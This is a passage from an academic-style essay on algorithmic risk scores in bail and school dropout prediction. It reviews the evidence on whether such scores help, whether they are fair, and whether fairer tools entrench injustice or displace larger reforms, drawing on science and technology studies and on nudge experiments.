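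In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students and found that the risk labels sorted them well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students.

To test whether the label helped, researchers compared students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, who were otherwise nearly identical. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect may have been zero. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that the state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first but never prescribed what to do for them. It also kept no systematic record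 of what schools did.

The system also had a fairness problem. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Since a lower score meant more urgent need, a school working down the list would have reached the white students first. Engineers could and should correct this, but the correction would only change the order in which students got help, and the help itself may not have worked.

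Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, spending and median income. They tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11 percent whom the full model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the 11 percent whom the school and district model rated most at risk.

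The researchers argue that this gap makes no practical difference. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it does so whether that chance starts at 61 or 68 percent, and only students already almost certain to graduate would gain less. Each model selects about 4,400 of the 40,000 students, so such help would produce about 220 extra graduates with either model.

The conclusion depends on help raising every selected student's chance of graduating on time by the same amount. Of the 4,400 students in each group, about 1,716 in the full model's group and 1,408 in the school-based group would fail to graduate on time. If tutoring enabled one in ten of those students to do so, the individual scores would yield 172 extra graduates and the school-based method 141. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label differed between groups of students,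 but their estimate was so uncertain that they could easily have missed a difference. They add that students in the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, which may make them easier to help.

Their second argument for targeting schools doesn't rely on this assumption. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. More than two-thirds of the students in these schools were Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. A state that directs money to schools can pay for smaller classes and better buildings, which it can't provide to one student at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data from entire schools or districts was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

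Targeting schools misses some struggling students in successful districts. About 10 percent of the students in the test fell outside the school-based high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. The method works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

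*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further, arguing that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a racialised history of stigmatising the "dropout". The Wisconsin results don't support that claim where graduation is concerned. The label probably helped a little or had no effect, and it is unlikely to have done large harm to students near the cut-off. The results fit a more modest criticism, that the state spent a decade identifying students it could have found from a list of schools.

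### Studying what helps

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the main ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose. The paper notes that clinicians in the 1920s assessed offenders to choose a treatment rather than to predict crime. Statistical tools based on age and criminal record took over in the 1970s, when many officials had stopped believing that rehabilitation worked. From the 1980s, developers added "criminogenic needs", such as unemployment and drug abuse, because treatment might change them, even though many of them predicted crime less well than a criminal record did. A judge can use a score based only on fixed facts to decide against releasing someone, but not to work out what would make release safer.

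Adding needs to a regression does not solve this, since a factor can predict crime without causing it. Unemployed defendants may be rearrested more often because they lack work, or because police patrol the places where unemployed people live. Job training would help only in the first case. Barabas and colleagues therefore want researchers to use causal inference, which estimates the difference that an action makes:

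effect = P(outcome with the help) − P(outcome without it)

Ranking people by risk can be a poor guide to how much an intervention would help each of them. If a text lowers one defendant's chance of missing court from 60 to 55 percent and another's from 35 to 20 percent, the first has the higher risk, but the text reduces the second's risk by three times as much. Trials like New York's text-message study can reveal such differences. Causal research can also look beyond individuals, since researchers can test the effect of a courthouse's opening hours as readily as that of a defendant's therapy. Movva similarly wants data scientists to study how institutions come to criminalise whole communities.

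In *Studying Up* (2020), Barabas and other co-authors proposed applying prediction to officials. They described a score that would estimate how likely each judge was to violate the Constitution by imposing unaffordable bail without due process. The title refers to the anthropologist Laura Nader's advice to study powerful people as well as poor ones.

*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a University of Chicago model that police departments have used to identify officers at risk of adverse incidents, so that supervisors can step in early. Compared with an existing warning system, it found 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have such an incident within a year, and it raised 50 to 60 percent fewer false alarms. Supervisors can act on the forecast by retraining or reassigning an officer. But this approach still places the problem in individual officers,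 and a department that retrains its riskiest officers may never examine the orders that send them out to make so many stops. Movva likewise argues that research on judges' implicit bias treats discrimination as a personal lapse and so draws attention away from the system.

### Scores that direct help

Defenders of prediction can reply that these objections apply to what officials do with scores, not to the scores themselves. Chicago's health department worked with the same university on a model that predicts which children are at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors can deal with the hazard before the child is exposed. Although the prediction is about a child, the remedy is to repair a home. *Judging Risk* notes that courts also use risk assessments to decide which offenders with mental illness or addiction they can safely send to treatment in the community. The First Step Act, a federal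 sentencing reform, relies on such assessments to allocate prison programmes.

These uses show that a score can lead to help instead of jail. The best evidence on whether that help works comes from schools. In a trial that began in 2014, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer chronically absent students. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also found evidence of fewer failed courses. Perdomo and colleagues report that it found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages, and that a two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. So there is some evidence that scores can direct useful help, but the measured benefits are small.

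An individual score is most useful when help is too expensive to give everyone and people in the same place differ a lot in how much they would gain. Court reminders are so cheap that a county has no reason to ration them. But a county that could pay for only 50 rides to court a month would have to choose who got them. A risk score might help, although the county could also just ask defendants whether they had a way to get there.

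## How technology shapes political conditions

A county can find out who needs a ride to court by asking. But if it already has a risk score, staff trained to calculate it, and a law that mentions it, the county may well use the score instead. The claim that a tool can make injustice harder to reform depends on commitments like these. Critics of design ethics draw their account of such commitments from science and technology studies, where scholars have debated for decades how far a technology can determine how people live together.

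### Flexible and inherently political technologies

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and describes two ways a technology can be political. One is for its design to settle a dispute in a particular community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory to break the skilled workers' union. Unskilled men could run the machines, but the castings were worse than those from the old process and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had broken the union.

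Technology can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. Stairs and buses shut disabled people out of public life mainly because designers had neglected their needs. Winner's fullest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepts that the developers did not intend to concentrate the industry. He blames a long pattern of research at public universities that tended to favour big agricultural companies.

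In these cases people could have built something similar with different effects. Other technologies, which Winner calls inherently political, leave less choice. Any state that owns an atomic bomb, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. A weaker version of the claim is that a technology is "strongly compatible" with a certain kind of politics but does not require it. Advocates of solar power, for example, believed it was compatible with local democracy in this way. Winner also separates conditions within a technology's operation, such as the bomb's chain of command, from effects on the society around it. For example, a government might wiretap ordinary citizens to prevent the theft of plutonium fuel.

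The distinction matters for design ethics because engineers can redesign a flexible technology, but the only important decision about an inherently political one is whether to adopt it.

A risk score requires records of past defendants and officials with the authority to collect and use them, but it does not require jailing anyone. Wisconsin's schools used scores to direct help, and Kentucky's legislators recommended release without money bail for most defendants. In Winner's terms, a risk score is therefore flexible, and at most strongly compatible with detaining people for what they might do. A court that already detains people on those grounds can add a score without changing much else. Critics can therefore argue that scores tend to support this kind of detention, which is a much weaker claim than that scores require it.

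Winner adds that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Later their choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". A points table needs hardly any equipment, and Kentucky replaced its old scoring in a single day. If risk scores become hard to remove, investment and habit must be the reason.

### The dispute over the low bridges

Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. About 200 overpasses cross the parkways Moses built on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Following Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. This would make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, to reach Jones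 Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the story about the bridges to two interviews that Caro conducted decades after the event, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also pointed out that ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Above all, parkways throughout the United States barred buses and lorries, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses therefore had little reason to pay for bridges high enough for buses.

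In a reply published alongside Joerges's article, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable. Berry (2015), writing on a historians' mailing list, quotes their remark that they had thought of publishing it alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they did not think it settled the matter. According to Joerges's *Scams cannot be busted* (1999), they called the story an urban legend and an "essentially inconcludeable narrative", and complained that he had not looked beyond Moses's intentions. In their view, artefacts are always ambivalent, so technology both does and does not have politics. Joerges answered that he had never offered his version as the final one.

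Woolgar and Cooper were too pessimistic, since some parts of the story can be checked. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three other parkways of the same period. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes the results:

| Parkway | Average clearance |
|---|---|
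| Southern State (eastbound) | 2.73 m |
| Bronx River | 2.94 m |
| Hutchinson River | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River | 3.13 m |

Moses's bridges were unusually low, which supports Shapiro. But by these averages, a twelve-foot (3.66-metre) bus would have struck a typical bridge on any of the four roads. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Campanella's view that the ban on commercial traffic protected the look of the early parkways and "had nothing to do with racial discrimination". But in an interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), Caro recalls Shapiro saying that Moses's side had a law passed against buses on the parkways to keep poor people, particularly poor people of colour, away from Jones Beach. Some buses still reached the beach. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable with several daily services from Flushing,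 in Queens.

Moses may well have wanted the bridges low for the reason Shapiro gave. But the example can't show that the bridges kept people out, because the ban would have stopped the same buses even if every bridge had been five metres high. The bridges could have mattered later, if legislators had lifted the ban and then found that they also had to rebuild the overpasses. The example therefore still illustrates how a physical barrier can outlast a legal one, which is the point a critic of risk scores needs.

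The harvester and the inaccessible buildings illustrate Winner's general argument without any disputed motive, so the argument doesn't depend on the Moses example. Yet the harvester's effects also depended on circumstances. Few growers bought one until the end of 1964, when Congress ended the guest-worker programme that had supplied Mexican pickers. Judging the effect of either the bridges or the harvester requires asking what would have happened without it. The same applies to risk scores. American courts were jailing people who could not afford bail long before they had the scores, and in some counties a score may make little difference to that practice, just as the bridges made little difference to the buses.

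Joerges argues that built things get their power from their "authorization", the rules about who may use them and who may speak for them. Kentucky fits this well, since the legislature's recommendation changed judges' decisions while the points table stayed the same. But Joerges goes too far when he says that the constraints built things impose depend on physical form only rarely and in trivial ways. A staircase can keep a wheelchair user out of a building they have every right to enter. The form of a score matters too. The 7 points for a pending case did more than anything else to put Ruth, the invented defendant, near the top of the moderate band.

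### Technological momentum

The opposite of Woolgar and Cooper's position is technological determinism, which Hughes (1991) defines in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. One of his examples is Lynn White's history of medieval farming. The heavy plough of northern Europe needed eight oxen, more than most peasants owned, so they pooled their animals and land. A village council had to coordinate the work, and in White's account this produced the medieval manor. Hughes admired how White connected ploughs, harnesses and villages into one system, but he thought the historians who argued against determinism had the better case. Louis Hunter, for example, had shown in 1949 how geography shaped the design of steamboats on the Mississippi.

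Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed a compromise that he called technological momentum. While a system is young and small, the society around it largely determines its form. As it grows, it acquires equipment, along with investors and trained staff who have reasons to keep it going. It then influences society more than society influences it. In an early study, he described German chemical engineers who had learned to make ammonia under high pressure. They looked for other products that would use the same plant and skills, and ended up making petrol from coal. The Nazi government agreed to buy the petrol in 1933.

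A system tends to continue in the same direction once people have carried out the basic decisions, but *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, goes too far in saying that it tends to do so indefinitely. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds later phases to Hughes's scheme, in which people reorganise a mature system, fight over it or let it decline.

A risk score could gain momentum from the people and rules around it, such as pretrial officers whose jobs consist of interviewing defendants, a vendor with a contract, or a statute that requires a risk level in every case. Kentucky has used some form of pretrial score for decades while revising the questions and points. This is consistent with momentum but is weak evidence for it, because a state may also keep a tool it finds useful. In Virginia, judges seemed to rely on their score less as the years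 passed. Judges can stop using a score immediately, whereas replacing a power grid means replacing wires and generating plants. Any momentum behind a score is mostly legal and organisational, so legislators can remove it faster than they could remove a grid.

### Why officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt numerical rules less because numbers are accurate than because outsiders distrust their judgement. A rule protects an official in a weak position because the decision seems to follow from the calculation. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules for dams and other water projects while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its decisions. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had a more secure position, could rely more on their own discretion.

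Albright gives a similar explanation of bail decisions, in which a recommendation shields judges from blame. However, Porter's account also implies that professionals with secure authority will resist numerical rules, as Kentucky's judges often did. The legislature there demanded numbers more than the judges did.

When officials defend detention by citing a score, an opponent has to challenge the method, which takes data and statistical training that few defendants have. A score could plausibly protect an unjust practice in this way. But critics can also test recorded scores. ProPublica could publish error rates for COMPAS because the software had recorded a score for every defendant, whereas nobody had recorded judges' private guesses.

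### Co-production and imaginaries

Porter treats numbers as a response to politics. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, thinks neither comes first. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she develops the idea of co-production, which is that people make their ways of knowing the world together with their ways of ordering society.

In bail decisions, the "moderate-risk defendant" began as a range of totals on a points table. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislators gave that range a legal consequence, so a classification that existed only because of the table now came with a recommendation for release. Judges' decisions also shape later tables, because developers can't observe how defendants would have behaved on release if judges jailed them. The data therefore reflect the court's decisions as well as defendants' behaviour, and an engineer who treats them as a description of defendants alone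 misses this.

With Sang-Hyun Kim, Jasanoff also introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a good future that institutions adopt and expect science and technology to bring about. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, whose governments made different policies for much the same technology. American officials presented it as a danger that a responsible state could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development.

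Senators Harris and Paul's plan to base release on risk instead of wealth contains an imaginary of this sort. Many people would prefer it to money bail, but it assumes that the state will go on jailing those it considers dangerous, so it excludes the future that prison abolitionists want. Such visions can matter even when the technology disappoints. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences" even if the belief is false. A legislature that expects a score to empty the jails might postpone other measures, which is part of what Green means when he argues that scores legitimise detention.

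Co-production is weak support for that argument because it does not predict the direction of a tool's effect. Kentucky's risk category came with advice to release people, while ICE's revised tool recommended detention for people in its low-risk category. A scholar could describe either as co-production. The concept helps researchers know where to look, but they need other evidence to show that a score has made reform harder.

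### One device, several uses

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the social construction of technology approach. Their main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men enjoyed the high-wheeled model of the 1870s because it was fast and difficult to ride, while many women and older people saw it only as dangerous. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its makers presented it as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it started winning. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility for such differences in how groups understand a device. They conclude that a device's properties can't explain its success, because groups disagree about what those properties are.

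In 1993, Winner complained that such writing shows "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice", a line the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in the same mailing-list discussion as Berry. The complaint is fair when applied to the bicycle study, which is mostly about how one design came to prevail. But interpretive flexibility also applies to consequences. Judges in Virginia, for example, used a score intended only to lengthen sex offenders' sentences as a reason for leniency. In a bail hearing, a defence lawyer can cite a low score and a prosecutor a high one from the same table.

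Green's rejection of technological determinism creates a difficulty for critics of risk scores. He argues that social, political and economic forces determine what a tool or a code of ethics does in practice, so he also rejects "ethical determinism", his term for the assumption that adopting ethics will lead to ethical technologies. If he is right, those forces also determine what a risk score does, and nobody can infer from the score alone that it will entrench injustice. A critic who claimed that every risk score must strengthen the jail would be making the same determinist assumption as an engineer who thought a fair score must make a court fair.

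Green claimed in 2018 only that a perfect score *can* reinforce injustice. Whether it does depends on context, which doesn't refute the claim but does mean that someone has to specify the conditions and check whether they hold.

### How to recognise entrenchment

An injustice that persists after a county adopts a score is not necessarily one that the score has entrenched. Entrenchment means that

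P(larger reform | score adopted) < P(larger reform | score not adopted)

for the same county over the same period. Suppose a county has a 20 percent chance of ending money bail within ten years. If the chance is still 20 percent after it adopts a score, the injustice will probably persist, but the score has not made it any harder to remove. If the chance drops to 10 percent, the critics are right about that county. If it rises to 30 percent, the score has helped the larger reform.

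No one can observe the same county both ways, but each of the theories suggests something that researchers could look for.

| Proposed cause | Evidence for entrenchment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The longer counties have used a score, the harder they find it to drop, because of jobs, contracts and statutes | Counties drop old scores as easily as new ones |
| Trust in numbers | Officials cite the score to turn down reforms that they had previously been willing to consider | Reformers use the score's recorded results to win changes |
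| Co-production | After adoption, legislators stop considering measures that don't sort people by risk | After adoption, legislators pass such measures, for example automatic release for whole classes of offence |

A jail that stays full after a county adopts a score is weak evidence for either side, since it might have stayed full without one. Simple comparisons between counties can also mislead. Places that adopt scores may already be keener on reform, which would hide any entrenchment the scores cause. Other places may adopt a score because they have already decided to keep money bail and want to be seen doing something, and a researcher who blamed the score for the lack of reform would repeat the mistake about the bridges. The order of events helps to separate these cases, so a researcher would want to know whether a proposal to end money bail had support before the county adopted the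 score, and what its former supporters said when they dropped it.

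## Whether a fairer tool makes larger reform less likely

A score could make a larger reform less likely in two ways, which need separate evidence. Legitimation makes an institution or practice seem more acceptable. Once a county's score has passed its fairness tests, residents who used to object to the jail may decide that the right people are in it. Reform displacement happens when a small fix reduces support or attention for a larger one. Legislators who have spent a session on the score may tell campaigners against money bail that they have already dealt with bail.

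Residents might think a jail is fairer because of the tool and still vote to end money bail. The tool can also make larger reform less likely without changing their opinion of the jail, if legislators who passed a bill to adopt it have no time left for a second one.

### Losing by winning

Green takes his account of legitimation from the "critique of rights", which legal scholars such as Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet developed in the twentieth century. They noticed that new legal rights often changed people's lives less than expected. For example, schools stayed segregated and unequal well after the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in Brown v. Board of Education. These scholars thought that the effect of a right depends on the political circumstances in which people try to use it, and that the language of rights hides differences in power and makes shared problems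 look like individual ones.

Tushnet uses "losing by winning" to describe the danger of winning a case with a principle that makes larger changes harder. Suppose the lawyer for Ruth, the invented defendant with 13 points, gets her released by stressing that her score is only moderate. The lawyer has accepted that a score is a good reason to release or jail someone, and a prosecutor can later use the same principle against a client with 14 points. Arguing that nobody should await trial in jail for shoplifting would have supported releasing both clients, though it might well have failed.

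Green thinks the danger is greatest with procedural rights, such as the right to a lawyer. When a poor defendant has a lawyer and still goes to prison, the result looks fair, so it is harder to argue that the law itself treats poor people badly. A risk score is also a procedural reform, because it changes how courts choose people for jail without addressing whether those people should be jailed.

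The argument is plausible, but the school example shows only that an injustice outlasted a reform. Schools are unlikely to have integrated sooner if the Supreme Court had upheld segregation. Green's evidence about risk assessments is slightly more relevant. Probation officers and other practitioners have told researchers that the tools give them defensible grounds for their decisions and make them less vulnerable to criticism. So officials feel safer, but we can't infer from this whether their critics have given up.

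### Preventive detention since Salerno

Green's clearest example of legitimation is preventive detention, which means jailing accused people because they might commit crimes if released. The Supreme Court first held it constitutional in 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*. Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented, calling it "incompatible with the fundamental human rights protected by our Constitution". Supporters of risk scores now present preventive detention as part of a "smart" or "modern" justice system. Green objects that people who set out to reduce jailing have ended up defending a power that was controversial a generation ago. He quotes Koepke and Robinson as saying that such reformers concede *Salerno*.

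The Court approved preventive detention decades before most counties had a risk score, so the scores can't have created its legal acceptance. They could have strengthened that acceptance, or spread it among people who would otherwise have resisted preventive detention. Checking this would require comparing opinion in places that adopted scores and places that didn't, before and after adoption, which Green doesn't do.

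Defenders of scores can also point out that judges could already hold people they considered dangerous by setting bail too high for them to pay. If a state replaces that with open preventive detention, the judge has to state the real reason, and a lawyer can dispute it. The practice may then gain legitimacy but also become easier to challenge.

### Who wants the larger reform

Green judges reforms by whether they reduce incarceration and lead towards abolishing prisons. Partial steps can meet this standard. For example, abolitionists support ending the death penalty and the use of criminal records to deny people housing or the vote. They object to reforms that make punishment more humane without replacing it. A more accurate risk score is suspect by this standard even if it works, because it makes detention look like a sound response to risk.

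Someone who rejects abolition could accept all of Green's causal claims and still welcome the score. A prosecutor who believes courts should hold dangerous defendants would say that detention deserves more legitimacy if the score has made it more accurate. A campaigner who wants to end money bail but keep preventive detention for violent suspects would worry about displacement but not much about legitimation.

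For anyone who does want the larger reform, a rough calculation shows how much displacement it would take to make a small fix a mistake. A county has 1,000 people in jail awaiting trial. A score would reduce that number by s, and ending money bail would reduce it by L. The chance of ending money bail within ten years is p without the score and q with it. Counting only the expected fall in the jail population, the score does more harm than good if

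s + q(L − s) < pL

If L is 500 and p is 20 percent, the expected fall without the score is 100 people. A score that frees 20 people is a net loss if q is below about 17 percent. For a score that frees 80, q would have to be below 5 percent. Displacement is therefore a more serious objection to fixes that achieve little, and the results from Kentucky and Virginia suggest that many risk scores achieve little. The calculation leaves out timing, which favours the score because its releases come first. It also counts every release as a gain. A voter who expects the end of money bail to cause more harm than it prevents would give L a negative value and see displacement as a benefit.

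### The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984

Green's main historical parallel is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Congress was concerned that federal judges' freedom to choose sentences was producing racial disparities, so it replaced much of that freedom with mandatory guidelines that tied each sentence to characteristics of the offence and the offender. The Act's stated purpose was to provide "certainty and fairness".

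The guidelines took power from judges, and much of it went to prosecutors. Suppose a prosecutor could charge a defendant with either of two offences, with guideline sentences of about two years and eight years. Before the reform, a judge who thought two years was right could often impose it in either case. Under mandatory guidelines, the choice of charge largely determines the sentence. The prosecutor can offer the lesser charge in return for a guilty plea, and the defendant has little hope of finding a more lenient judge at trial. According to the research Green cites, the result was a "punitive explosion" in which incarceration and racial disparities increased.

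It is uncertain how much of this increase the guidelines caused, and Green doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. The act that created the guidelines also abolished federal parole, so prisoners served more of their sentences. In 1986 Congress added long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences, which would have constrained judges even without guidelines. State prisons, which hold most American prisoners and don't follow the federal guidelines, also filled up in these years. The guidelines probably added to the increase by stopping judges from softening harsh laws, but they can't account for all of it.

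The parallel is also weaker evidence of legitimation than it looks. The transfer of power to prosecutors alone could explain the harm, even if nobody came to see long sentences as fairer. The episode is a better warning about binding rules, like the software that ICE rewrote to recommend detention, than about advisory scores that judges can ignore. Binding judges to a risk score would raise the question of who controls the facts that go into it.

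### Nudges and the carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested displacement more directly in climate policy by studying nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they recall that people were debating whether nudges weaken support for stronger policies, but had little evidence.

In their first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions and a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Half the participants then decided only whether to introduce the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second.

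In some later versions of the study, the researchers varied whether participants voted on the nudge before or after the tax.

| Version | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support when the nudge was also on offer, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out again, new participants | 45% | 26% |
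| Same, but with a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Different order of decisions | 61% | 43% |
| Different order, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The second and third gaps were not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern is consistent. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the tax. It should have reduced that support if people simply disliked introducing two policies at once, so participants were probably treating the green nudge as a substitute for the tax. On average they rated the green nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Voting on the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge.

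A final experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. When participants considered the nudge first, 60 percent supported the tax, compared with 70 percent when they considered the tax first. Some of those who saw the nudge first also learned that it would do little, because most emissions come from other sources. Of these, 72 percent supported the tax. Another group learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent of them supported the tax. Neither message made the nudge noticeably less popular.

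If bail policy works the same way, whoever proposes a risk score could easily guard against this effect by telling legislators how few people such scores have got out of jail. But participants in the experiments had a motive to believe in the painless alternative, because a carbon tax would cost them money. Most voters would pay nothing if their county ended money bail. Fear of crime might give them a similar motive, though these experiments can't show that. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes of reading about the policies.

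### Attention as a limited resource

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, build a much broader argument on such results. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame" treats it as a matter of rules and institutions. Both men had spent years designing i-frame policies and now think this was a mistake. They say the policies achieved little. In 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals. They also fear that such work has drawn support away from taxes and regulation. They cite a study in which Japanese households randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, and a meta-analysis in which environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support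 for policy.

Displacement can also occur without a change in public opinion, because officials have limited time and researchers have limited funding. Chater and Loewenstein add that the preference for randomised trials favours individual remedies. A researcher can text every second defendant a reminder but can't easily abolish money bail for every second defendant, so the evidence for reminders will usually look stronger.

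Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, makes a similar complaint about research on criminal justice algorithms. She says that attempts to fix bias through better data, audits and technical standards, which she calls "tech-reformism", have become a major response to biased algorithms, while structural causes have received relatively little attention. One such cause is that the people affected by the tools have no say in their design. Her argument is conceptual, and she doesn't test whether work on technical fixes has crowded out work on structural causes.

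Some of this displacement of larger reform may be deliberate. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from Chater and Loewenstein's later book, blames corporations and behavioural economists for promoting personal choices as the answer to systemic problems. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains from a small fix because it changes little.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, tested the effect on attention with 1,800 participants, using examples from climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who had read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to propose such policies than people who had read about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to hold individuals responsible for the problem, and to donate to a group that educates individuals instead of one that seeks systemic reform. A county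 that spends a year discussing defendants' risk factors might similarly come to see defendants as the whole problem.

### Experiments that found no displacement

Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues ran two experiments for *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (2025). In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated a set of ten climate policies that was mostly individual, mostly systemic or evenly mixed. In the second, about 625 Australians rated eight individual policies, rated eight systemic ones or took a science quiz. In both experiments, the groups did not differ significantly in their support for government climate policy or in how far they held the government responsible.

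Ghasemi's participants rated lists of policies and never had to decide which to introduce. The study was not a direct replication of the carbon-tax experiments, and nobody appears to have published one. Both sets of results could be right if people support small and large measures together but support the large one less when the small one is offered as an alternative. Ghasemi and colleagues warn that presenting individual actions as substitutes for systemic policies could reduce support for those policies.

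The paper also describes an experiment by other researchers in which the effect reversed. Remembering their past environmental actions made people less supportive of a carbon tax, but not if they also thought about how those actions fitted their values. A person who recycles may be less likely to support the tax if they think "I have done my part" than if they think "I am someone who cares about this".

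Surveys that follow the same people for years can test whether such effects last. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports on a study by Ghasemi and collaborators that used annual surveys of almost 2,800 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who did more for the climate at home were also more likely to sign petitions and support climate policy. But taking up more green habits in one year did not make someone more or less likely to do those things the next year. The simplest explanation is that people's existing values drive all of these behaviours. The study therefore counts equally against the hope that small steps lead to bigger ones and the fear that they replace them.

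The evidence is mixed. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes a study in which interventions focused only on personal behaviour could reduce people's willingness to vote or protest over climate change. Displacement doesn't always occur, and seems to depend on how the small fix is presented. UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026) reports Ghasemi's view that the panel study does not dismiss concern about governments and companies using consumer behaviour to shift responsibility away from themselves. Surveys of the public also can't show what happens among officials, and in bail policy, legislators and judges make most of the decisions. The closest evidence on officials is the experiment with public policy graduates, which did find displacement. Just over half of those graduates had held a job that influenced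 policy.

### A fairness label on a bail algorithm

No experiment appears to have tested whether calling an algorithm fair makes people more willing to accept a detention decision, or less willing to support structural change. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It surveyed 595 American adults about an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and recommends whom to release on bail. Some participants learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different demographic groups. Others read that it was equally likely to recommend release for defendants from any group, that it favoured historically marginalised groups, or that it favoured historically privileged groups.

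Promising equal treatment raised support for the algorithm by about 0.8 points on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with giving no information. Liberals and conservatives rated this version similarly. Non-white participants rated the version that favoured marginalised groups more highly than white participants did. A fairness label can therefore make a bail algorithm more popular, and the label that appealed across these groups described formal equality, which Green considers inadequate.

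Some participants first read that the bail system had long discriminated against certain groups, but this made no significant difference to their opinions of any version. In the carbon-tax experiments, people did change their minds when told how little the small fix would do. Telling people plainly what the tool leaves unchanged may therefore be more effective than reminding them that the system is unjust.

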